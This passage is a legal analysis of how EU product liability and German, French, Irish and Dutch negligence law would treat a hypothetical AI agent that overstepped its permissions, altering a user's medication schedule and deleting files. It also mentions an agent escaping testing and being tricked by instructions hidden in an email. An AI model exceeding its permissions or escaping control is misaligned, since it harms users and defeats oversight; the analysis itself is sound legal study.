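The shop has no claim under the directive. If it is a company, it cannot claim because only natural persons can. If it is a sole trader's business, the directive still does not cover the lost sales, which are pure economic loss, or any order records the agent corrupted, which are professional data. Privacy breaches and discrimination are not grounds for a claim under the directive either, though they may be under other laws.

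The company cannot limit its liability to the home user through its terms of service, and member states cannot cap it. The old rules allowed a cap on a manufacturer's total liability for personal injury and excluded the first €500 of property damage, but the German government notes that both limits have gone. For a product with many small failures, removing the €500 threshold may matter as much as removing the cap.

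### Whether the agent was defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers what the public at large may expect and all the circumstances, including how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, whether it can learn new behaviour, and which other products it works with.

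The company's best argument is that nobody can expect perfect software. The agent works as intended in 99,999 of every 100,000 sessions, and under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. The company could add that it followed the Code, tested the agent thoroughly and stayed well within its own limit.

The user has the better case. The company sold an agent that works within permissions each user sets, and the agent ignored hers. Keeping a medication schedule in a calendar is also an ordinary, foreseeable use. If one bottle in 100,000 exploded in a customer's hand, the low failure rate would not help its maker. The company might reply that bottles differ while every customer has the same software, so the failures are a residual risk of the design. But under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable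 for the harm that behaviour causes.

A warning would not be a defence either, because under Recital 31 a manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. The confirmation prompts the company rejected would count against it because they show that a safer design was available, but they would not prove a defect on their own.

Later cases may be easier for claimants because all users have the same software. A court can find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning for pacemakers in Boston Scientific (C-503/13, 2015). If a German court found version 1.0 of the agent defective, the next claimant might only have to show that she used version 1.0. The company would presumably argue that software versions are not a production series, but the comparison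 is easier to make for identical copies than for pacemakers.

It is still unclear how strict courts will be. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first judgments will show when software faults lead to compensation.

### Whether Article 55 is a product safety rule

Article 7 also requires courts to consider "relevant product safety requirements". If Article 55 of the AI Act is one of them, breaching it could make a defect much easier to prove. The directive does not define the term, which can be read in two ways.

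On the narrow reading, product safety law means the EU's usual scheme, in which the law sets requirements for a product, the manufacturer checks that the product meets them and often adds a CE mark, and national authorities monitor the market. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems largely follow this scheme, but its rules for general-purpose models do not. They require no CE mark, the Commission supervises compliance, and many of the duties concern how a company manages risk. The directive supports the narrow reading to some extent, because it aligns its definitions with the 2008 decision behind the usual scheme and repeatedly refers to "product safety and market surveillance legislation".

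On the broad reading, whether a rule counts as a safety requirement depends on its purpose. Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks that include harm to health and safety, and to protect their models against attack. The directive expressly includes cybersecurity requirements that are relevant to safety. It also treats a missing logging function as a breach of a safety requirement if the function is legally required, so a rule can qualify without setting a physical limit such as a maximum temperature. Recital 46 mentions the EU's general product safety regulation only as one example.

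The broad reading seems better for the duties to reduce risk and secure the model, because the directive is meant to protect people and does not limit the term to laws that require a CE mark. It is much less convincing for the documentation and copyright duties in Article 53. A court could reasonably disagree, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

A court could consider the Code when it decides what safety people may expect, as it might consider a voluntary technical standard. Article 7 refers to product safety requirements without the word "mandatory", and the court has to look at all the circumstances anyway. The presumption in Article 10, however, refers to "mandatory product safety requirements", so breaking a commitment under the Code cannot trigger it unless the company also broke a binding rule.

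Meeting every commitment in the Code would not prove the agent was safe. Safety requirements are one factor among several in deciding whether a product is defective, and the Code's measures mostly address risks to society. The company's limit of 5 unauthorised actions per 100,000 sessions does little to show how much safety a person managing her medication may expect.

The court would also consider whether the Commission had the agent withdrawn or the company recalled it, but would not presume a defect from either. The company can release an update without admitting that the previous version was defective, so it has little reason to delay a fix for fear of lawsuits.

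### Obtaining the company's records

The home user cannot see the company's test results when she sues. To obtain them under Article 9, she must present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her medical records, the altered schedule and her permission settings should meet this standard. The court must then order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate.

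A signatory's Model Report, test results and incident reports are obvious candidates for disclosure. The court can order the company to compile scattered data into a new document and to present it in a form that is easy to understand. It can't dismiss a request just because a document contains trade secrets, but it can limit who sees them, for example by ordering redactions or closing part of a hearing. The claimant could probably obtain the test results on unauthorised actions but not the company's research on biological weapons, because the research is unrelated to her injury.

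In its comments on the bill, *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce (DIHK) argues that these rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure, expose companies to fishing expeditions and force them to prepare elaborate documentation. The documentation objection is weaker for signatories, which have to write most of these documents anyway. The German government expects the disclosure rules to cost German companies a total of about €26,000 a year. That seems far too low if AI cases become common, since a single dispute over test data could cost more.

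If the company withholds evidence that it has to disclose, the court presumes that the agent was defective. Never testing the product could also weaken the company's defense, even though it would have no test results to withhold. A claimant who faces excessive difficulties because of technical complexity can benefit from another presumption, described below, and missing test results could make those difficulties easier to show.

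The user and the company can each ask for the other's evidence. The company can ask for evidence such as the user's phone settings or messages about when she took her medicine if it shows that it needs them for its defence.

### When the court presumes a defect or its cause

Apart from cases of withheld evidence, a court presumes a defect when the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or when it obviously malfunctions during foreseeable use.

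The presumption based on breach of a safety requirement probably wouldn't help the home user, even if Article 55 counts as such a requirement. She would have to show that the company breached Article 55, and the company appears to have complied. Her injury also came from a fault that is unlikely to be a systemic risk, so Article 55 was arguably not meant to protect her against it. The presumption would be more useful if a company had skipped its tests for cyber offence and its agents had then wiped the files on thousands of private computers, because that is much closer to the harm Article 55 is meant to prevent.

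Arguing that the product obviously malfunctioned is more promising for the claimant. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. An agent that changes a medication schedule without permission is almost as clear a case, once everyone agrees that it happened. In the medication example, the company's own engineer confirmed it on 8 March 2027.

If the facts are less clear, the user can rely on Article 10(4). Under this rule, a court must presume a defect or its causal link to the damage if the user shows that it is likely, and proving it would be excessively difficult despite disclosure. She does not have to explain how the AI system works or why it makes her case hard to prove. This does not reverse the burden of proof, because she still needs some evidence.

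The company's test results could help it here. Suppose another user finds a changed calendar entry, and no log shows who changed it. If users make and forget such changes in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, they cause 2,000 cases a month, compared with the agent's 200. The agent would then be responsible for only about 9% of unexplained changes, and the claimant would struggle to show that it was the likely cause. These figures depend on how accurate the tests are, though, and a log of the agent's actions would be far better evidence for whichever side was right.

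Once the home user has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused her injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Wrong doses are a typical result of a wrong medication schedule. The company could rebut this presumption with evidence that she had stopped using the schedule, and it can rebut the other presumptions too.

The company could also argue that she should have noticed the change. The directive lets a court reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault. If a court held her 20% responsible for the injury but not for the loss of her photographs, she would receive €64,000 for the injury and €3,000 for the photographs. A third party's fault does not reduce compensation. If a defect in the agent had let an attacker trick it with instructions hidden in an email, the company would still owe her the full amount.

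### Defences about release and updates

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This could protect a company whose agent escapes during testing in the United States and destroys a European's private files. The defence is less clear if staff in an EU office were already using the agent for work. Under the directive, a company can put a product into service by using it commercially in the EU, even if it developed the product only for itself. The injured person could also sue for negligence, where the release date does not decide the case.

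Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose only after release, but this defence is of little use to the company. It does not apply to defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates while these remain within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. If the agent had no defects in January and an update in April made it exceed its permissions, the company would be liable for the fault.

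A court also judges a product's safety as of the moment it left the manufacturer's control, which may never happen with an agent that runs on the company's servers. People may be entitled to expect a safer agent in 2029 than in 2027, and the company could not then rely on having met the standards that applied at the original release.

A provider that lets customers download its model has a little more protection. If a customer does not install a safety update the provider offers, the provider may have a defence, or the court may reduce the customer's compensation. The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that leaves a dangerous fault in software under its control may be liable for the harm it causes.

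Claims normally expire ten years after the product's release, so most claims about the original agent would end in January 2037. The limit rises to 25 years for an injury that takes longer to appear, and a substantial modification starts a new period for the modified product. Within these limits, the user has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible.

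### Compliance with legal requirements

A manufacturer is not liable if the defect is "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". To use this defence, a signatory of the Code has to prove that a legal requirement caused the defect. Showing that it followed the Code, or that it obeyed the law while making the product, is not enough.

The company fails both parts of the test. The Code is voluntary, so it is not a legal requirement. Even if it were, complying with it did not cause the defect. The company chose to accept one unauthorised action in every 100,000 sessions and to leave out the confirmation prompts, and no measure in the Code required either choice.

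A change in wording since the 1985 directive gives the company another argument. Under the old directive, quoted in a legal opinion that vLex reproduces, the defence required compliance with "mandatory regulations issued by the public authorities". The new directive refers to "legal requirements" instead. If the Code is part of EU law, as some readings of James Elliott suggest, the company could argue that the Code's measures are legal requirements. But companies can decline to follow the Code, so its measures are hardly requirements, whatever their legal status.

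The Commission can no longer give the Code general validity. Doing so might have turned the Code's measures into legal requirements, but it would not have protected the company, because the Code would still have left the decisive choices to the provider. Common rules under Article 56(9) would not protect the company either if their wording were similarly open.

The defence could work with a more specific rule. Suppose a binding rule required every agent to delete any text that mentions a dose of a controlled drug, and the agent therefore removed a painkiller from the user's schedule. The company would have a good defence, because it could not both obey the law and avoid the defect. A safeguard that the Commission made binding by decision might have the same effect, though the user could object that the company had proposed the safeguard itself and could have offered a better one.

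### The state of scientific and technical knowledge

The company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. A company that has tested its model with state-of-the-art methods might expect this defence to be its strongest argument.

The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997). The 1985 directive already contained this defence. A British law applied it if a producer of similar products could not "be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into negligence, because a producer could escape liability by showing that it had taken the industry's usual precautions.

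The Court dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British courts would interpret the law in conflict with the directive, and could not cite any judgment that did so. According to BIICL's *Commission v UK*, a summary by a British legal research institute, the Commission would have been wiser to wait for a British court to apply the law.

The case is important mainly because the European Court of Justice interpreted the defence as depending on the objective state of knowledge, including the most advanced, rather than on what the producer knew or what its industry usually did. That knowledge must have been accessible when the producer released the product. The new directive keeps this test but extends the period until the product leaves the manufacturer's control.

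The defence fails in the example because the company found the defect before release and recorded it in its Model Report. The defence concerns whether anyone could discover the defect, so it does not matter that the company could not predict which session would go wrong.

A company that tested less would be no better off. With 100,000 test sessions, it would have had a 37% chance of never seeing the fault, but with a million, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. Since the larger test was technically possible, the defect was discoverable, and the company could not rely on its ignorance as a defence. A signatory that tests carefully under the Code therefore does not lose a defence that a careless competitor would keep, although its testing makes it easier to prove that the defect was discoverable.

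The defence could succeed if a model failed in a way that no available method could reveal. Reports from independent evaluators who had looked for such failures and found none would be valuable evidence. But proof that the company followed the Code would not be enough, because someone else might have published a better test. If a rival laboratory had found the problem but kept its results secret, the company could argue that the knowledge was not accessible.

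The defence also weakens over time for an agent under the company's control. Suppose researchers published a method in 2028 that exposed a hidden fault, and the company kept selling the agent unchanged. If the agent injured someone in 2029, the company would struggle to rely on the scientific knowledge of 2027.

National law can remove the defence. Member states may keep existing exceptions if they notify the Commission, or create new ones for specific types of product if those are proportionate and serve the public interest. A state that wants a new exception must generally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. The German government proposed removing the defence for certain genetically engineered products but not for software. In a country that made an exception for AI agents, a company would have to pay even for a defect that nobody could have found.

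### When another company builds the agent

Following the Code is most likely to help a provider that supplies only the model. The manufacturer of a defective component is not liable if it proves that the finished product's defect came from that product's design or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave to the component's manufacturer.

Suppose a small firm builds the agent on the company's model. Under Article 53 and the Transparency chapter, the company tells the firm that the model sometimes exceeds its permissions, and that agents should check every change before making it. The firm leaves out the check. The company can then use its documentation to argue that the agent's design caused the defect. If the company had not disclosed the fault, the firm could hardly have designed around it, and the defence would be much weaker.

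The documentation does not guarantee success. A court might decide that a model which ignores permissions is defective, and that both companies contributed to the injury. The user could then claim the full €83,000 from the provider, which is likely to have more money than the firm. The provider could try to recover part of it from the firm under national law. Under the German bill, each company's share depends mainly on who caused more of the damage. If the court attributed 70% of the damage to the model, the provider would bear €58,100 and the firm €24,900.

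### What the company would have to pay

If the company built the agent itself and the law of the user's country follows the directive, the claims would probably end as follows.

| Claim | Likely result | Effect of following the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Home user's medical costs and lost earnings, €80,000 | She wins, possibly with a deduction for her own fault | The tests and incident report help her prove the defect and its cause |
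| Her pain and suffering | The company pays whatever national law allows | No direct effect |
| Her photographs, €3,000 | She wins if they were private and she could not restore them for free | Monitoring records may confirm who deleted them |
| The shop's lost sales, €200,000 | The claim fails | None |

The company has to expect more than one claim. Suppose half of the 2,400 unauthorised actions a year each destroy private data that costs €200 to restore, and three cause injuries as expensive as the home user's. The losses would come to €480,000 a year. Many people would not sue over €200, but the directive allows others to bring claims on their behalf, and national rules on collective actions could make these worthwhile.

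The confirmation prompts would prevent nine out of ten of these events, and so about €432,000 of the expected losses. The Code allowed the company to leave the prompts out, but the directive gives it a financial reason to reconsider.

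## Defending a negligence claim under national law

The shop in the example lost €200,000 in sales and has no claim under the Product Liability Directive, so it has to rely on national law. The same applies to a business whose records the agent deleted, or a person harmed by an agent that escaped from testing. The court will usually ask whether the company took reasonable care. Following the Code is relevant evidence of that, but its weight depends on the country.

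### Which country's law applies

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, gives courts in every member state except Denmark the same rules for deciding which country's law applies. Normally the law of the country where the damage occurs governs the claim, wherever the defendant acted. If an AI agent designed in California wipes a company's files in Munich, German law applies.

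Article 5 of Rome II has a special rule for damage caused by a product, which covers negligence as well as strict liability. The court looks first to the law of the country where the injured person lives, provided the product was on sale there. If a woman who lives in Lyon takes the wrong doses on holiday in Galway, and the product was on sale in France, French law would apply instead of the Irish law that the general rule would select. Rome II does not define "product", though courts will probably treat software as one now that the directive does.

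A contract can change which country's law applies to a negligence claim. Businesses can choose the law for claims between them before any damage happens, if they negotiate the agreement freely. Consumers can agree to a choice of law only after the damage has happened. A court may also apply another country's law if the claim is manifestly more closely connected with that country, for instance through an existing contract.

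Under Article 17, a court assessing the defendant's conduct takes account of the safety rules in force where and when the defendant acted, "as a matter of fact and in so far as is appropriate". In the standard example, a German court applying German law to an accident in Ireland would still consider that drivers there keep left. The European Commission (2006) explained that the words "in so far as is appropriate" emphasise the court's discretion. A provider could therefore point out that it obeyed looser rules in the country where it designed its model, but the court could still find it careless.

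The Code fits Article 17 of the Rome II Regulation badly, because the recitals describe safety rules as "regulations" and the Code is voluntary. This matters little in practice, since a court can treat the Code as evidence under whichever negligence law it applies. The governing law also determines who has to prove what. An Irish court deciding a claim under German law must apply the German burden of proof, but it follows its own procedure for obtaining documents.

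### Germany

Under section 823(1) of the German Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or a similar right must pay for the damage. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has repeatedly held that anyone who creates a danger must take the necessary precautions to protect others (Bundesgerichtshof, 2022). Manufacturers must therefore design and make products safely, warn users about remaining dangers, and monitor products after sale.

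Someone outside a company can rarely prove what went wrong inside it. In a 1968 case about a contaminated vaccine that had killed a farmer's chickens, Germany's Federal Court of Justice shifted part of the burden of proof to the manufacturer. The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective when it left the manufacturer and that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer then has to prove that it was not at fault.

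The court explained what a safe design requires when it ruled on airbags in June 2009 (VI ZR 107/08). DGUV's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009) reproduces the judgment in full. A BMW's side airbags had gone off while the car was moving. The driver said he had only hit a pothole or swerved onto the verge, the airbags had injured an artery in his neck, and he had a stroke later. The appeal court dismissed his claim because it thought better technology was too expensive and went beyond the state of the art.

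The Federal Court of Justice sent the case back. A manufacturer must take the precautions that the latest science and technology make possible, as far as can reasonably be expected of it. Common practice in the industry does not set the standard, because a whole industry can lag behind what is possible. A manufacturer need not use a safer design until that design is ready for series production. *Haftung des Autoherstellers für eine „brandgefährliche“ Standheizung* (Spitzer, 2010), a note on a car heater that posed a fire risk, shows that Austrian law applies the same test.

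Whether a precaution is reasonable depends above all on the size of the danger, and manufacturers must do more when life or health is at stake. The court also considers production costs, users' habits, the likely effect on sales, and the ratio of cost to benefit. In the airbag case, an expert suggested ultrasonic sensors around the car. The appeal court called such systems complex and costly but did not establish the facts needed to weigh those costs against the danger.

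BMW had recalled the previous version in 1999 for the same problem and believed new software had solved it. The court held that a manufacturer cannot treat a danger as undiscoverable if it knew about the danger and wrongly thought the problem was fixed. The company in the example is in a worse position than BMW because it knew its agent still had the fault.

The airbag judgment concerns industry practice and does not discuss written standards, which German courts have dealt with in many other cases. The best-known are DIN standards, which the Bundestag's research service describes as private recommendations without legal force. *Rechtsprechung zu technischen Normen und normenähnlichen Dokumenten* (Wilrich, 2016) analyses 69 judgments on standards and similar documents. Courts often presume that a DIN standard reflects accepted technical practice unless someone shows otherwise. In 1983 the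 Federal Court of Justice called standards a usable measure of care, partly because experts write them, but added that a court can demand more.

In a 1994 case, complying with a DIN standard did not protect the defendant from liability. The company made electrode cables with plugs that fitted into mains sockets, and it knew that somebody had died as a result. The court held that meeting a DIN standard is not enough if technology has advanced or if use has revealed dangers that the standard does not yet address. It found that the company should have followed a draft of the revised standard, especially since one of its own employees chaired the group writing it.

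Signatories sit on a taskforce with the AI Office, so they may hear about better tests before the Code includes them. A signatory that learned of such a test in 2028 could not safely wait for the next version of the Code to start using it.

Two care-home cases illustrate that a standard can help the injured person and that its absence does little to help the defendant. lazarus.at's *BGH-Urteil* (2019) reports on a woman with a mental disability who suffered severe burns after running a bath that was too hot. The Federal Court of Justice used a technical standard on water temperature to help define what the home should have done. In the later case, a resident with dementia had climbed out of a window. No standard required homes to secure their windows against this, but the same court held that a home must protect such a resident if the danger is recognisable (Bundesgerichtshof, 2021).

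### France

Under Article 1240 of the French Civil Code, anyone whose fault causes damage must make good that damage, and Article 1241 extends this to negligence and imprudence. Neither article limits the kinds of loss that can be compensated. The claimant normally has to prove the fault, the damage and the causal link between them.

French judges compare the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position, so a defendant can be at fault without breaking a written rule. In 1951 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, accepted that a writer could be at fault for leaving the physicist Édouard Branly out of a history of radio, although no statute required him to mention Branly.

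Under a 2009 decree, French technical standards are voluntary unless the government makes them mandatory. A judge can use them as evidence of what a careful professional does, but compliance does not rule out fault. Even official permission to sell a product has not protected manufacturers. In 2006 the Cour de cassation upheld a finding of fault against UCB Pharma, which had sold the drug Distilbène for use in pregnancy. Scientific publications had warned of the risks, and the company had done nothing in response.

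In 2023, the same court held in cases about the diabetes drug Mediator that patients could sue the manufacturer for fault as well as for a defective product. Its examples of fault were keeping a product on the market while knowing about its defect and failing to be vigilant about its risks. The company's decision closely fits the first example. Following a voluntary code is unlikely to excuse that kind of conduct if a state authorisation does not.

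Breaking a voluntary commitment can expose a company to liability. After the tanker *Erika* sank off Brittany in 1999, French courts found the oil company Total at fault for how it had applied its own system for inspecting ships. Total did not have to set up the system, but the judges measured its conduct against it. A signatory would face a similar argument if it kept selling an AI agent after the rate of unauthorised actions passed the limit the signatory had set.

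### Ireland

Irish negligence law comes mainly from earlier judgments. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person and caused the damage. To decide what was reasonable, courts weigh how likely the accident was, how serious the harm could be, what it would have cost to prevent, and how useful the activity is.

Irish judges usually learn about technical standards from expert witnesses, who cite them as evidence of good practice. Common practice carries more weight in Ireland than in Germany. In Bradley v CIÉ (1976), a railway signalman fell from a ladder and argued that his employer should have fitted a safety cage. The Supreme Court rejected his claim because other railways did not fit such cages and the need for one was not so obvious that leaving it out was unreasonable.

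The rule for professionals is similar. Under Dunne v National Maternity Hospital (1989), a doctor who follows a general and approved practice is not negligent unless the practice has a defect that should be obvious to anyone who gives it proper thought. A substantial number of reputable practitioners must follow the practice, but it need not be universal. Most leading Western developers have signed at least part of the Code, so a provider could argue that the Code's methods meet this test. It is unclear whether Irish courts would extend the test to AI developers.

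Following common practice did not protect the solicitors in Roche v Peilow (1985). They had not checked whether the builder of their clients' new house had mortgaged the land. Solicitors generally did not check at that stage, but the Supreme Court held that the practice was obviously dangerous for clients and easy to improve. The home user could argue the same about selling medication-scheduling software with a known fault.

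Following the Code therefore probably helps a provider's defence more in Ireland than in Germany, but only for choices that the Code or common practice supports. The Code did not recommend leaving out the confirmation prompts.

### What the shop could recover

The shop bought the agent from the company, so the shop's best claim is probably for breach of contract, although the terms may limit what it can recover. If a small firm built the agent instead, and the shop has no contract with the model's provider, negligence matters more, and the three countries differ sharply in how they treat it.

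| | Germany | France | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a customer sue the seller in negligence as well as in contract? | Yes | Generally not | Yes |
| Can the shop recover lost sales from a provider with which it has no contract? | Generally not under section 823(1) | Yes, if it proves fault, causation and a certain loss | Uncertain, because courts accept such claims only in limited situations |
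| How can a claimant get the company's documents? | The court can order specified documents | A judge can order documents, even before a lawsuit | Discovery of documents that are relevant and necessary |

In Germany, a business whose records the agent deleted has a stronger claim than the shop, because German courts have treated deleting data from someone's own hard drive as property damage. This reasoning is harder to apply to files in the cloud.

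The Code cannot create a claim for a loss that national law does not protect against. If a German court rejects the shop's claim because it concerns only lost sales, the court does not need to consider how carefully the company tested its agent.

### Rulings on harmful AI output

European courts have begun to hold companies responsible for what their models produce, but most cases concern false statements. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from claiming that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact. In June 2026 the Munich Regional Court I held that Google can be liable for false information in its AI search summaries. Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Google muss für KI haften* (2026) reports that the judges treated the summaries as Google's own statements and no longer as mere references to sources.

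*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the Aachen Regional Court took a slightly different approach a few months later. Google's AI Mode, which writes answers to search queries, had confused a doctor with another former professor and attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes. The doctor complained on 28 August, the day he found out, but Google refused to act, and a lawyer's letter in September also failed. The court then issued an interim injunction against Google as a *Störer*, a person who contributes to an infringement and can be ordered to stop it.

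These rulings are weak guides to a negligence claim. German law does not require fault for an injunction against a false statement, so the judges did not need to decide whether the companies had tested their models carefully. Rome II also does not cover defamation or privacy claims, so national rules determine which law applies to them. The Aachen case is still a warning for providers, because a company that ignores a clear complaint will struggle to show that it acted carefully after receiving it.

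A business that uses a model can also be held responsible. According to *KI-Chatbots* (2026), the Hamm Higher Regional Court held in a ruling reported in November 2026 that companies are responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. That leaves open whether such a company could recover its loss from the model's provider.

A Danish lawsuit may bear more directly on reasonable care. Heute's *Klaus vertraute auf ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a 60-year-old man is suing OpenAI, alleging that he lost his home because he followed ChatGPT's advice to stop paying rent. His lawyers would have to address both whether he should have relied on the advice and whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

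No European court is known to have used the Code to judge whether a provider took reasonable care, so arguments about its role in negligence rest on how courts have treated other standards.

### Whether the Code will become the expected standard

The Code is one of the few detailed texts a judge can consult when deciding how a careful company tests a frontier model. Independent experts wrote it, the Commission found it adequate, and most leading Western developers signed it. A claimant could argue that any company that does much less than the Code sets out is careless, even if it never signed. *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, calls the Code "far closer to a baseline" for compliance with the AI Act. That remark concerns regulators, but judges could easily come to see the Code the same way.

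A non-signatory such as Meta could argue that it was free not to sign. German practice suggests that this argument would not help much. DIN standards are also voluntary, but Wilrich found that courts use standards whatever their formal status and rarely ask who took part in writing them. One small German court found a scaffold unlawful simply because it lacked a safety barrier that a DIN standard required.

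Meta would do better to argue that the Code was written to address large-scale harm, while a negligence claim concerns harm to a particular person. A company could fall short on the Code's tests for biological weapons risks and still have taken reasonable care to prevent its agent from mishandling users' calendars. This argument is weaker for measures that also protect individuals, such as testing an agent with realistic tools and monitoring it after release, and a company that did neither would find the omission hard to justify.

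The Code may also become outdated before its first review, which may not come until July 2027. Its "state of the art" requirements keep pace with research, but they also make the Code less useful as a defence. The Code does not name the best available test, so a signatory cannot cite the Code to prove that it used that test.

A court may demand more than the Code does, as the German and Irish rulings show. It may also give the Code less weight on questions that involve a choice between competing interests. Wilrich notes that Germany's Federal Administrative Court advises caution with standards on such questions, because the legislature should weigh those interests. One such question is how many injuries to accept in return for a more convenient agent, which the Code leaves to the company by letting it set its own acceptance tiers.

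The Code will probably become a minimum standard for how providers test, monitor and document their models, but it is much less likely to determine how safe those models have to be. It would therefore help claimants suing companies that ignored it more than it would help companies that followed it, although a signatory would at least avoid the accusation that it never looked for faults.

### Proof of care and proof of foresight

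A company is generally negligent only if it could have foreseen the harm and failed to take reasonable steps against it. The million test sessions in the example are evidence that the company took reasonable steps, because it looked hard for faults, but also that it could have foreseen the harm, because it knew about this fault.

Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) argue in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?* that fault-based liability is poorly suited to generative AI because large language models behave unpredictably. They were writing about the AI liability rules that the Commission later withdrew. Their objection is strong when nobody can explain or anticipate a failure. But testing under the Code makes some failures predictable, so a person injured by a signatory's model may find fault easier to prove than their argument suggests.

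How the company responded to its test results matters more than the fact that it tested. Suppose three companies sell the same agent. One never tested it, one found the fault and fixed most of it, and one found the fault and released the agent unchanged. The second company has the best defence. The first can say that it did not know about the fault, but a court would ask why it did not run a test that others ran. The third, the company in the example, has to defend its decision to release the agent unchanged as reasonable.

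That decision could have been reasonable. Every useful product carries some risk, and a company that openly measures a small risk has behaved better than one that avoids finding out. A court should therefore be reluctant to treat a candid risk report as an admission of negligence. However, the report does not explain why the company rejected a safeguard that worked.

A failure to warn could be a separate ground of liability. Under the airbag judgment, a serious suspicion of danger to health is enough to require a warning if the manufacturer cannot reasonably remove the danger through design. The company disclosed the fault to the AI Office in its Model Report, which users do not see. If it gave users no warning, a German court could presume that the home user would have followed a clear one, for instance by keeping her medication schedule somewhere else.

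### Whether the company should have added a safeguard

The company rejected prompts that would have asked users to confirm each change or deletion. Lawyers sometimes express the question for the court as B < P × L, a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). No court in the three countries has to use the formula, but each can weigh the same factors. In the airbag judgment, the court compared the German approach with an American test of risk and usefulness.

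Given the losses assumed earlier, the expected harm is €40,000 a month, half of it from lost data. The prompts would prevent €36,000 of that harm.

The cost depends on how often the prompts appear. The table assumes that the agent makes an average of one change per session, each prompt takes three seconds, an hour of a user's time is worth €15, and engineering costs €10,000 a month. It compares the rejected prompts with a narrower version that covers only health entries and permanent deletions. It assumes the narrower version appears in one session out of 50 and catches the same harm.

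| Each month | Confirm every change | Confirm only health entries and permanent deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 20 million | 400,000 |
| Users' time | About 16,700 hours | About 330 hours |
| Value of that time | €250,000 | €5,000 |
| Engineering | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Total cost | €260,000 | €15,000 |
| Expected harm prevented | €36,000 | €36,000 |

On these figures, the company had a good reason to reject prompts for every change, because they would cost about seven times as much as the harm they would prevent. Even with 368 events a month, the top of the range estimated from its tests, the prompts would prevent only about €66,000 of harm.

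It is much harder to justify rejecting the narrower prompts. They cost less than half of what they save, and the €18,000 of data loss they would prevent each month would make them worth having even if nobody were ever injured. If the company's records show that it considered only the more annoying version, the home user has a strong argument that it gave up too early.

The company might answer that people soon click through prompts without reading them. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) raises a related doubt about human oversight of AI, since people react slowly and rare errors are hard to spot. But in the company's own tests, its prompts stopped nine out of ten unauthorised actions, so it would need evidence that they would work less well over time.

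A judge would not decide the case on the arithmetic alone. The table leaves out pain and suffering, and under German law a manufacturer must take more care when health is at risk than when only property is. A judge might also object to weighing three seconds of many users' time against one person's hospital stay. These points favour the home user, who would probably succeed in Germany and have a good case in France and Ireland. In France, however, she would normally have to sue in contract, because she bought the agent from the company.

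The company's position gets worse once it knows the fault has hurt someone. If it kept selling the agent unchanged after its engineer's finding in March 2027, and a second user took the wrong doses in May, it could no longer call such an injury a remote possibility.

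## Claims that rest on a breach of the AI Act itself

An injured person could argue that the provider owes compensation because it broke Article 53 or 55 of the AI Act, rather than because it failed to act as a careful company would have. This argument matters most to claimants like the shop. Under German law, a claimant normally cannot recover sales lost through someone else's carelessness, but can if the defendant broke a law that protects the claimant against such losses. The Act does not specify whether Articles 53 and 55 protect claimants in this way, and no court is known to have decided the question.

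### The German and Dutch tests

Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, anyone who breaks a law "intended to protect another person" must pay for the resulting damage. Liability also requires fault, even if the law in question can be broken without it.

A law passes the German test if it aims, even secondarily to a public purpose, to protect individuals or a particular group against harm to a specific interest. The claimant must belong to the protected group and have suffered the kind of harm the law guards against. Courts also consider whether the legislature might have wanted a breach to lead to damages. Breaking the Code would not be enough, because the claimant must show a breach of a legal rule and the Code's commitments are voluntary.

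Dutch law reaches a similar result by starting with a broad rule and then narrowing it. Under Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, breaking a statutory duty is normally unlawful towards anyone it harms, and pure economic loss is not excluded. But Article 6:163 removes the duty to pay if the broken rule does not serve to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

The Dutch Supreme Court applied this strictly in 2004, after an unsafe barge called *Linda* had passed an official inspection and later sank. It held that the inspection rules served the safety of shipping in general and did not protect an unlimited group of third parties against unforeseeable financial losses. A provider would argue that Article 55 is similarly limited. A Dutch claimant who fails on this point can still bring an ordinary negligence claim and argue that the breach helps to show carelessness.

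French courts generally do not ask whom a rule protects. If the shop were in Lyon and had no contract with the provider, a proven breach of Article 55 could count as fault, and the next question would be causation.

### What EU law demands of national courts

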